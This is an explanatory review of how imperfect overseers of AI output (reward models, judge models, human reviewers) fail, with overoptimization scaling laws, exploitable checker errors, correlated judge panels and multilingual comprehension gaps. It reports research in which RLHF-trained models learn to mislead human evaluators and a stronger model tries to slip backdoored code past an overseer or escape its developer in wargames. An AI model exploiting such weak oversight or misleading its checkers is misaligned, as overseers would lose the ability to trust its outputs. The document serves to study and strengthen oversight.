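With 100 replies, the chance that the overseer misreads at least one is 1 − 0.366, or about 63%. The overseer reads as well as before, but if any of the 100 replies is misread, a misread reply is now selected.

Choosing does help against bad replies that the overseer recognises. Suppose that 20% of replies are bad, and that the overseer mistakes a share m of all replies for excellent but scores the remaining bad ones below every good one. The service then sends a bad reply if the overseer misreads at least one of the n, or if all n are recognisably bad. The probability is

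1 − (1 − m)^n + (0.2 − m)^n

| Replies to choose from | m = 0.1% (pairwise accuracy 99.5%) | m = 1% (95%) | m = 5% (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| 3 | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

With m at 1%, choosing among three replies cuts the failure rate from 20% to 4%. With 23 or more replies, though, the service would do better to send the first one unread. The more replies there are to choose from, the lower m must be for the overseer to reduce the failure rate. The limit is about 2.2% with ten replies and about 0.22% with 100.

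This is close to a worst case, because the misread replies outscore every good one. If 10% of all replies were excellent and tied with the misread 1%, and the service broke ties at random, the failure rate would level off at about 9%. Real replies to the same question tend to share mistakes, so failures would cluster on certain questions.

When a reply is chosen from many, the outcome depends on how the overseer judges the few that score highest. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, describes a theoretical result showing that the accuracy a developer can reach with an imperfect checker depends on the end of its ROC curve where false alarms are close to zero. AUC averages over the whole curve, so it gives little information about that end.

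### How true quality rises and then falls

Developers had often seen a language model's answers get worse while their scores from a reward model kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

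They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of KL divergence, the gain in gold reward follows

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

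where α reflects how much the early optimization helps and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

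The decline after the peak is gradual. If the gold reward peaked at the best of 100 answers, the formula implies that the whole gain would disappear only at the best of about 5 million. The invented example above gets worse much faster because it counts outright failures, and an average reward can stay fairly high while a small share of answers becomes dangerous.

Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so reward models did not suddenly become robust at any size in the tested range. There did seem to be a threshold for the amount of training data. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved steadily after that. Gao and colleagues add that some of their other, internal findings contradict the result that larger models needed just as many comparisons as smaller ones before they began to improve.

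Random noise in the scores can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose that a score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow bell curves. On average, the share of any gain in score that is real is then

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real, and true quality keeps rising as long as the score does. True quality falls only if the overseer errs in a particular direction on unusual answers. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

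The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model on people's preferences in a single step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

How far a developer can safely optimize depends on how much the overseer has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under simplified assumptions

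gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit. In the experiments, the best achievable reward grew roughly with √(log M) as M rose from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by 40%.

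This puts languages with few human comparisons at a disadvantage. For best-of-n selection, K is roughly log n − 1. The upper and lower bounds that Aouad and colleagues prove therefore imply that a service with a hundredth of the comparisons can usefully choose among only a tenth to a hundredth as many replies. Transfer from other languages would reduce this disadvantage, since a reward model can learn from English comparisons some of what makes a Swahili answer good.

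### Mistakes that training can find

Many developers now train models with automatic checkers that mark each answer right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than how often it makes one. If the mistakes are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

J = H − F

the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For a reviewer who passes 80% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, J is 0.4. With J above zero, the model should still learn, only more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

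In one of the experiments they review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. When the researchers reversed half the rewards, which makes J 0, it learned nothing. So the trained model's performance can drop suddenly even though the checker's discrimination declines smoothly. Llama 3.1 8B was less tolerant and collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

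By the same logic, a judge that is worse than chance would train a model to give worse answers. A model trained on the preferences of Prometheus 2 8x7B would probably become less safe in Basque and Swahili, where that judge usually chose the unsafe answer.

A judge's leniency on its own does less damage in training than when answers must reach a fixed passing score. The usual training methods compare each answer's score with the average for the same question, so a bonus that the judge gives to every Swahili answer cancels out.

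A checker's most harmful mistakes are those that a model can learn to cause. In a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer with a certain feature, and the model's success rate ended at 0.6% instead of 86%. A different feature left it at 64%, and one that was rewarded only half the time did not cause such damage. The harm depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward it brought. Chance also matters. In another experiment, training against a judge model collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed.

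Gaps in comprehension are systematic, since a reviewer who doesn't know the Swahili negative *-si-* will miss it every time. A reviewer who can't tell the safe painkiller message from the dangerous one gives both the same score, so training favours neither. But if the dangerous one looks better to the reviewer, perhaps because it is shorter or uses more familiar words, training will steadily push the model towards it.

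### Why test accuracy is a weak guide to training

An overseer's accuracy on a fixed test predicts how well it chooses among a few answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's test score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87. But test accuracy does not reliably predict how well a model trained with that overseer turns out, so developers cannot simply choose the most accurate overseer.

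Test scores predicted the results of training less well. Malik and colleagues trained a model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models that shared its base model and had learned from similar kinds of questions gave similar results whether they had scored 50% or 68% on the test (guessing gives 25%). Some of the top scorers, which had a different base model or had learned from different kinds of questions, gave much worse results.

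A further reason is that the fixed test contains other models' answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. The one trained only on existing answers from other models was right on 76% of pairs of such answers, but on only 59% of pairs written by the model it would be used to train. One trained only on answers from that model was right on 63% of the other models' pairs and 66% of that model's own. Training with reward models that did well on other models' answers but badly on the trained model's own tended to raise scores without raising quality.

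Even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training slow if it gives nearly the same score to everything. Razin and colleagues moved the true rewards closer together without changing their order, and a model trained on them improved more slowly than models trained on less accurate rewards. A judge that gives a default score to whatever it doesn't understand may have this problem. In the 23-language experiment described earlier, reward scores varied least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, so a model might improve more slowly in those languages than in English. Training methods that rescale the scores for each question would remove some of the difference.

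Some scoring errors also matter more than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a wrong score has little effect if the model rarely produces the answer being scored. A wrong score can even help if it steers the model away from a mediocre answer it would otherwise settle on. Accuracy measures that accounted for these effects usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

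*R-Align* (2026) compares two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three standard tests. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the judges' scores rose steadily in both cases. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general questions, science, code and following instructions, which a developer watching only the judges' scores would have missed.

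Accuracy does seem to be a good guide in some settings. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong correlation between the accuracy of reward models and how well simulated robots learned from them. The reward models were all versions of one model, which the researchers had trained on recordings of the simulated tasks, and they differed less from one another than reward models from different developers do. The accuracy test also resembled the work the reward models did when training the robots.

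### When the judged system becomes more capable

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to spot. In one result that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Even if it accepted every right answer, its J with the strong model would have been only 0.17, and anyone using it to estimate that model's accuracy would have got far too high a figure.

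*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models this ability gap as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players, and the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

A player's rating in the game depends on its general ability, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume the rating follows a straight-line version of the S-curve, staying flat at low ability, then rising, then levelling off. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. For four more realistic games, the researchers used simpler fits, either a straight line or a line that levels off.

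In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers and tries to choose the right one. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden fault in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer. More capable models were better overseers in all four, though only slightly in Backdoor Code. In Debate and Wargames, more capable opponents were barely harder to beat.

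The researchers then calculated how often nested oversight would succeed, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and four steps with an 85% chance each have only a 52% chance of all succeeding. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge that picks a side at random in Debate is right half the time, so Debate's figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers calculated all four rates from the fitted lines and didn't run the chains.

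Between the two plateaus, the overseer's win rate falls gradually in this model. Starting from an even match, an overseer whose game rating falls by 100 points wins 36% of the time instead of 50%. At 200 points behind it wins 24%, at 300 it wins 15% and at 400 it wins 9%. The win rate would fall sharply with general ability only if a small change in that ability produced a large change in skill at the game. If each point of general ability were worth five points in the game, a 100-point fall in ability would cut the overseer's chances from 50% to 5%.

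An overseer that has reached the upper plateau can't improve, but its opponent may still be getting better. The overseer could then start to fail without having changed, and repeating its original test would not reveal this. On the lower plateau, losing more ability makes no difference, because the overseer already can't do the job.

The games are a loose stand-in for comprehension, because all the players could read the English text and differed in general ability. A model with a high Chatbot Arena rating can know very little Yoruba, and its rating as an overseer in Yoruba could then be far below what the fitted line predicts. The researchers also assumed the straight line in the middle instead of testing it against other shapes, so their results are weak evidence that oversight declines linearly.

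### People judging answers they can't easily check

Selection on human approval has the same weakness as selection on a judge model's scores. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out cases where people prefer what only appears right, such as a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards the kinds of answers people approve of. People had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, even though nobody had instructed them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on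 questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. The increase might be smaller for people who can check more carefully.

More time doesn't always help, though. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people judged a model's answers on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language few people know. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

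In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, alone and then again after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Reading arguments for both answers before the chat didn't improve overall accuracy, but it seemed to help on the questions the model got wrong.

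The second study gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes of online research per question. One Lojban question asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in whether they used *klaku* (cry) or *krixa* (scream), so even a reader who knew every other word would have to look those two up. Across all subjects, people averaged 74%, or 73% with a list of research questions written by GPT-4. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. That is a poor way to check an answer with only one error, because most of its claims will be true.

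Recchia and colleagues question the more hopeful results of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. When they reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered what they already knew and trusted the model on the rest, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

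Ten more people researched the questions from the second study without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers seems to have pulled people towards the model's accuracy, which helped the weakest researchers and held back the best.

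## What a partly competent overseer can still contribute

The people in Recchia and colleagues' first study could have done better than GPT-3.5 only by overruling it on questions they understood better than it did. A partly competent overseer can try something similar by ruling only on the cases it understands, but this fails if it doesn't notice what it has missed. It can also judge a translation instead of the original, which fails if the translation leaves out the fault, or vote with other overseers, which fails if they all miss the same thing.

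### Ruling only on the clear cases

When an overseer sometimes abstains, its coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, and its error rate on accepted cases is the share of those verdicts that are wrong.

The reviewer from the mixture formula is right about 90% of the replies they understand and 55% of the others. Suppose they understand 50 replies out of 100. If they rule on all 100, they make 27.5 mistakes on average. If they know exactly which replies they understand and pass the rest to a fluent colleague, their coverage is 50% and their error rate on the replies they rule on falls to 10%. If they judge their own understanding imperfectly, they might rule on 40 of the replies they understand and 20 of those they don't. Their coverage is then 60%, and they make 4 + 9 = 13 mistakes on average, an error rate of about 22%. If their confidence is unrelated to their understanding,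 their error rate stays at 27.5% however many replies they pass on.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turned this idea into a procedure with a guarantee. A judge model compares two answers and accepts its own verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using a few hundred pairs that people have already labelled. They start with a very strict threshold and loosen it step by step, each time calculating an upper limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts. They stop before that limit exceeds the target. If the target is 10% and the limit has to hold with 90% confidence, the judge needs at least 22 accepted verdicts on the labelled pairs, even if all of them are correct, before any threshold qualifies.

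A weaker model can judge the pairs of answers it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger model. In a test on chat answers, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were used in that order, and the target was 85% agreement with people. The sequence gave verdicts on 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random divisions of the data. GPT-4 made less than a fifth of those verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people only 78% of the time.

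Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a less demanding rule. For a target error rate α, they choose the loosest threshold at which the labelled examples satisfy

(1 − α) × wrong accepted verdicts − α × right accepted verdicts ≤ −1

With α at 10%, ten right verdicts and no wrong ones are enough, and 100 accepted verdicts can include up to nine wrong ones. The rule can be looser than Jung and colleagues' because it guarantees only that the error rate will be within the target on average over many sets of labelled examples. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities to measure confidence. A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first therefore gets a low confidence score.

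Weak judges meet the guarantee by ruling on fewer cases. With a 10% error target on the MT-Bench questions, Badshah and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could rule on 25% of pairs and Llama 3.1 70B on 54%, although their accuracies on all pairs were close (74% and 77%). Llama's confidence was also better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. With a 5% target, coverage fell to 2% and 7%. A weak overseer may therefore be safe to use but leave nearly all the work to someone else.

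The guarantee holds only if the labelled examples resemble the cases the judge will evaluate in use. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from some models and tested them on answers from others, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. A new language could be a much bigger change. Even a threshold set on the right mixture of languages limits only the average error rate. If 90% of accepted verdicts are in English with an error rate of 8%, and 10% are in Swahili with an error rate of 28%, the overall rate is 10%.

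### Whether overseers know what they have missed

Readers seem to have only a rough idea of how well they have understood a text in a second language. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the text's difficulty explained 8% of the variation in scores among readers who didn't know all the words (a correlation of about 0.28). Keeping only the half who found the text easiest would have raised the average score by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. This evidence is indirect because the experiment compared different people reading one story. A reviewer has to compare many texts, and one person may be better at telling which of two texts they found harder.

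Some gaps are also easier to notice than others. Readers usually notice when they don't know a word. But the Moroccan reader who takes a Levantine greeting for "go to hell" recognises every word. Many of the Egyptian annotators who labelled other dialects as Egyptian also recognised every word, or thought they did. A reviewer who has never learned the Swahili negative may read *usinywe* as another form of "take". Abstaining helps with the unknown word but not with the greeting or the verb, because a reader who misunderstands those doesn't doubt their reading.

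Models have a similar problem, and it tends to be worse outside English. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Confidence matched accuracy best in English on every measure. The probabilities a model gave to its answers were the most reliable measure, and the confidence it stated as a number was the least reliable.

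*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports four sets of results for high- and low-resource languages. The AUC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 58% to 78% in high-resource languages and from 51% (close to guessing) to 62% in low-resource ones. In all four sets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger in low-resource languages. An overseer that abstains when unsure would therefore have a less reliable signal in low-resource languages, where it most needs one.

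The problem also occurs in languages with plenty of training text, such as Mandarin. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 18% of the answers that GPT-4o worded confidently in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English.

Stated confidence is a poor guide even when a model judges in English. In all 12 combinations of judge and test that Badshah and colleagues tried, its AUC was between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0.50 is chance level. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked a judge model to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions of them. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but only 15 when it contained strong information and the predictions were almost perfect. With no information, the model predicted equal numbers of each side,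 so it may have been confident that an undescribed die was fair.

Low confidence can also have two different causes. The judge may not know the answer, or it may know that experts disagree about it. Only in the first case does it help to ask an expert. Lail separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human labels, and adding the labels that people have already provided. The total uncertainty about the next label is then

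total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + uncertainty about where the experts stand

More labels reduce only the second term. Lail compared ways of choosing a tenth of about 3,100 sentence pairs, each already labelled by 100 people, for more labelling. Ranking by the second term removed 15.0 units of error, and ranking by total uncertainty removed 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3, too close to 15.0 for the difference to matter. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method recognises unfamiliar material. For a service working in several languages, it is still sensible to start by sending the experts more cases from the languages with the fewest checked examples.

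Passing a case on helps only if the next overseer does better. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this with small models that answered questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and passed the ones they were least sure about to a larger model of the same family. On reading comprehension, the Qwen3 models reached 66% accuracy when the small model passed on the half it was least confident about, compared with 62% for a random half and 79% for the best possible choice. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, confidence was no better than chance at picking out the mistakes that the larger model would correct (average AUC 0.51). Even on the fifth of the questions where they were most confident, the small models got 63% to 86% wrong, and both models failed on about two-thirds of all questions.

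With a single confidence threshold, the share of questions passed on also varied between languages, by 30 percentage points in one setting. English was usually at a disadvantage, because the small models were more confident in it and so passed on fewer of its questions. These models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the confidence of larger models may match their accuracy better.

### Judging a translation

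If a text is translated into a language the overseer reads well, the overseer doesn't need to know the original language but also no longer sees the original text.

The round-trip translation test described earlier provides the best evidence on how well a judge works from English alone. To check their three judge models, Burkert and colleagues had three professional linguists score 300 of the same round trips from 1 to 5. The texts had passed through 12 languages, including German, Khmer and Dzongkha. The judges' average scores correlated with the linguists' average scores at 0.80 for high-resource languages, 0.77 for the middle group and 0.78 for low-resource languages. The judges were small, cheap models, and they agreed with each other more closely than the linguists agreed with one another.

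This line is much flatter than in any study where judges read the rare language themselves, largely because of the study's design. The linguists, like the judges, saw only the original English sentence, its back-translation and a note on what meaning had to survive, so nobody had to read Dzongkha. The result shows that judges compare two English texts equally well whatever language one of them has passed through, but it leaves open whether the back-translation is faithful to the translation it was made from.

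The gap between the judges' and linguists' scores still varied slightly by language, with the judges scoring 0.29 points lower for high-resource languages, 0.35 lower for the middle group, and exactly the same for low-resource languages. A fixed pass mark would therefore be slightly more lenient for low-resource languages, perhaps because mistakes in those languages are of a different kind.

The translation in between can be wrong without any sign of it in the English. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions may cancel out. The same model translated both ways, so it could use the wrong Fijian word for "twice" and then translate that word back as "twice". A Fijian reader would get the wrong instruction, but the judge would see a perfect match. Using a different model to translate back into English would make this less likely, unless that model had learned the same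 mistake.

Translation also hides faults in the wording. The Finnish sentence *Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen* has the wrong ending on "Thailand" (it should be *Thaimaahan*), but its English translation, "We were supposed to go to Thailand", is correct. An overseer who relied on a translation to check the Finnish in a public notice or school textbook would miss this kind of error.

Having a model check the original directly may not catch such faults either. Linguists wrote sentences to test models on points of grammar that English lacks. The two best models were right about 68% of the time, and most scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models mainly erred by accepting sentences with mistakes. These results exaggerate the weakness, because the linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five test models got wrong, and models did far better on ordinary errors. Still, some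 of the models that translated best were weak at grammar, so how well a model translates a language is an unreliable sign of whether it can check writing in it.

A translator that repairs faults of meaning is more dangerous than one that makes random errors. Suppose an English-speaking reviewer passes 95% of good replies and 10% of bad ones when the translation is accurate. If the translator reverses the meaning of 5% of replies at random, the reviewer passes about 91% of the good replies and 14% of the bad ones. If the translator instead tends to produce sensible text, and so turns 20% of the bad replies into good English ones while translating the good replies correctly, the reviewer still passes 95% of the good replies but also 27% of the bad ones. The service might notice random reversals because some good replies are held back for no reason, but the only sign of repairs is harm to the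 people who receive the bad replies.

This could happen with the painkiller message. A translation model that has seen a lot of medical advice might turn *unywe dawa hii* into "do not take this medicine" because that is what a leaflet for pregnant women would say. These studies did not measure how often models make such repairs. Showing the reviewer the original next to the translation would help them catch faults that take little knowledge of the language to spot, such as a changed number or drug name. It would help them catch the missing syllable only if they knew to look for it.

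Whether a judge should translate a reply before checking it depends on the language and the kind of fault. A judge that works best in English probably loses little by reading a translation to check a German reply for a wrong dose. But a round-trip translation through Fijian preserves less than a third of the meaning on average, so the judge may do better reading the original. Models most often lost what a sentence implied or who had done what, so that "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". A reviewer looking for veiled threats or sarcasm in a translation would therefore miss more than a reviewer checking facts.

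### Pooling several weak judges

A group of weak judges can be much better than any of its members. If 25 judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least 13 are right is

Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25 − k), for k from 13 to 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from 25. The answer is about 85%. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. The same theorem works against judges who are right less than half the time.

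| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

On the Basque safety pairs, five of the six evaluators in the earlier table each chose the refusal about a third of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of the five would choose it 21% of the time.

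A majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge even when each judge is right more than half the time, because voting reduces random mistakes but makes shared ones more likely. Suppose 25 judges are each right 90% of the time on half the cases and 30% of the time on the other half, where a misleading cue fools most of them. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right on nearly every case in the first half but only 2% of those in the second, so it is right about 51% of the time.

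Real judge models share many of their mistakes. A common way to express this is the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges one adds, the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. At that correlation, a panel of 25 judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right only a little over 60% of the time.

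The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the cases, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 cases; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

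These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. The best judge is also easier to identify afterwards than in advance. But majority votes also generally failed to beat the best judge in the earlier multilingual studies.

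Better judges may be less independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of 130 models overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is like kappa, but it uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among models of similar ability from different developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

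Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. On one test, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies evidently can still make the same mistakes. Ten judges built from five smaller open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

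Adding weaker judges to a panel of strong ones makes it more independent but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a safety test, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. Weaker judges seem most worth adding when the strong ones are only slightly better at the task.

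Models acting as judges also tend to give higher marks to models that make mistakes like their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers to hard exam questions without a reference answer, and all nine showed this bias even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A panel of judges similar to the model they oversee would therefore tend to approve the same mistakes.

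A panel most needs members who fail on different cases. A Swahili speaker with no medical training and a pharmacist reading a translation are both only partly competent, but for different reasons. The service could hold back any reply that either of them objects to, since a majority vote makes little sense for two people. If each catches 60% of the bad replies and wrongly objects to 10% of the good ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84% of the bad replies and delay 19% of the good ones. Two reviewers who learned Swahili from the same incomplete course might still catch only 60% together, because they could miss the same replies.

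An overseer that knows different things from a stronger model can also help train it. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gain was usually bigger when the two models had made different mistakes before this training. Part of the gain came from knowledge that the larger models already had and the training brought out. But on questions that the smaller model got right and a large model trained on the correct answers got wrong, the larger models were right 42% of the time, so the smaller models seem to have taught them something new.

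## What to test before an overseer is deployed

Researchers often use judge models in languages where nobody has checked them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* surveyed 33 papers to see how researchers had checked that their judges were reliable. In 23 papers, they compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. In two, including Fu and Liu's, they tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and the other eight had no check. Ten of the 33 used only GPT models as judges. The survey covers one archive up to November 2025, and practice may have improved since.

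A judge that counts as checked may not have been checked in most of the languages researchers use it for. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, because a set of English ratings already existed. Of the eight papers without any check, three used judges in low-resource languages. In one, researchers used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on how many languages it covers. Another treated a judge's preferences as the correct answers in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yoruba.

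The survey recommends validating a judge in every language it will be used in and having people evaluate at least some of the outputs. It also recommends using an established metric where one works as well as a judge. For example, chrF, which compares strings of letters in an answer with those in a reference answer, can detect an answer written in the wrong variety of a language. Finally, it recommends checking more than language ability, because a judge may read a language well and still not know the culture or the subject. An appendix presents this advice as a checklist, condensed here.

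| Topic | Questions for the researchers |
|---|---|
| The judge | Would a metric without a language model do as well? What are the risks in this application? Did you compare several judges? |
| The languages | How much text does each language have? Did you validate the judge's verdicts in each one? Did you separately validate the model's general ability in each one? Did you give confidence intervals for each one? |
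| The people | Did people evaluate some of the data in every language? How did you choose them, and what do they know of the language and subject? Did you allow for disagreement and cultural bias? |

This covers what researchers should report, but a service choosing an overseer also has to decide what to put in the test.

### What a qualification test needs

The test should measure comprehension separately, because verdicts alone don't show why an overseer goes wrong. After judging a set of replies, the reviewer can answer questions about what those replies told the patient to do. If the questions came earlier, one about the dose would prompt the reviewer to check it. The questions should cover negatives, amounts and conditions, since ordinary reading tests mostly cover main ideas. A reviewer who understood the replies but passed the bad ones needs medical training or clearer rules, while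 one who misunderstood them needs better Swahili or a translation. If a reviewer judges well but understands little, the test probably contains a shortcut, such as bad replies being shorter than good ones.

Planting errors is the easiest way to get verified labels. A competent person confirms that a reply is correct, changes one thing and confirms that the change makes it dangerous. The tester should record the kind of error and how subtle it is, because an average can hide a complete failure to catch one kind. Suppose a reviewer catches 36 of 40 wrong numbers, 32 of 40 wrong drug names and none of 20 reversed negatives, for an overall detection rate of 68%. If half the dangerous errors in real use are reversed negatives and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, the reviewer will catch only about 43%. Harmless changes, such as a reworded sentence with the same meaning, are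 also worth planting. If the reviewer's verdict changes for those too, the reviewer may be reacting to unfamiliar wording.

The test should include correct replies, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Some of the correct replies should look odd, with rare clinical terms or an unusual but appropriate dose, since a half-fluent reviewer is most likely to reject those by mistake. The proportion of bad replies also matters, because people who know that half the replies contain errors will probably read more carefully than they would in a normal week, when nearly all the replies are fine. A service can get a more realistic result by mixing planted errors into the reviewer's ordinary work, as long as it removes them before they reach a patient.

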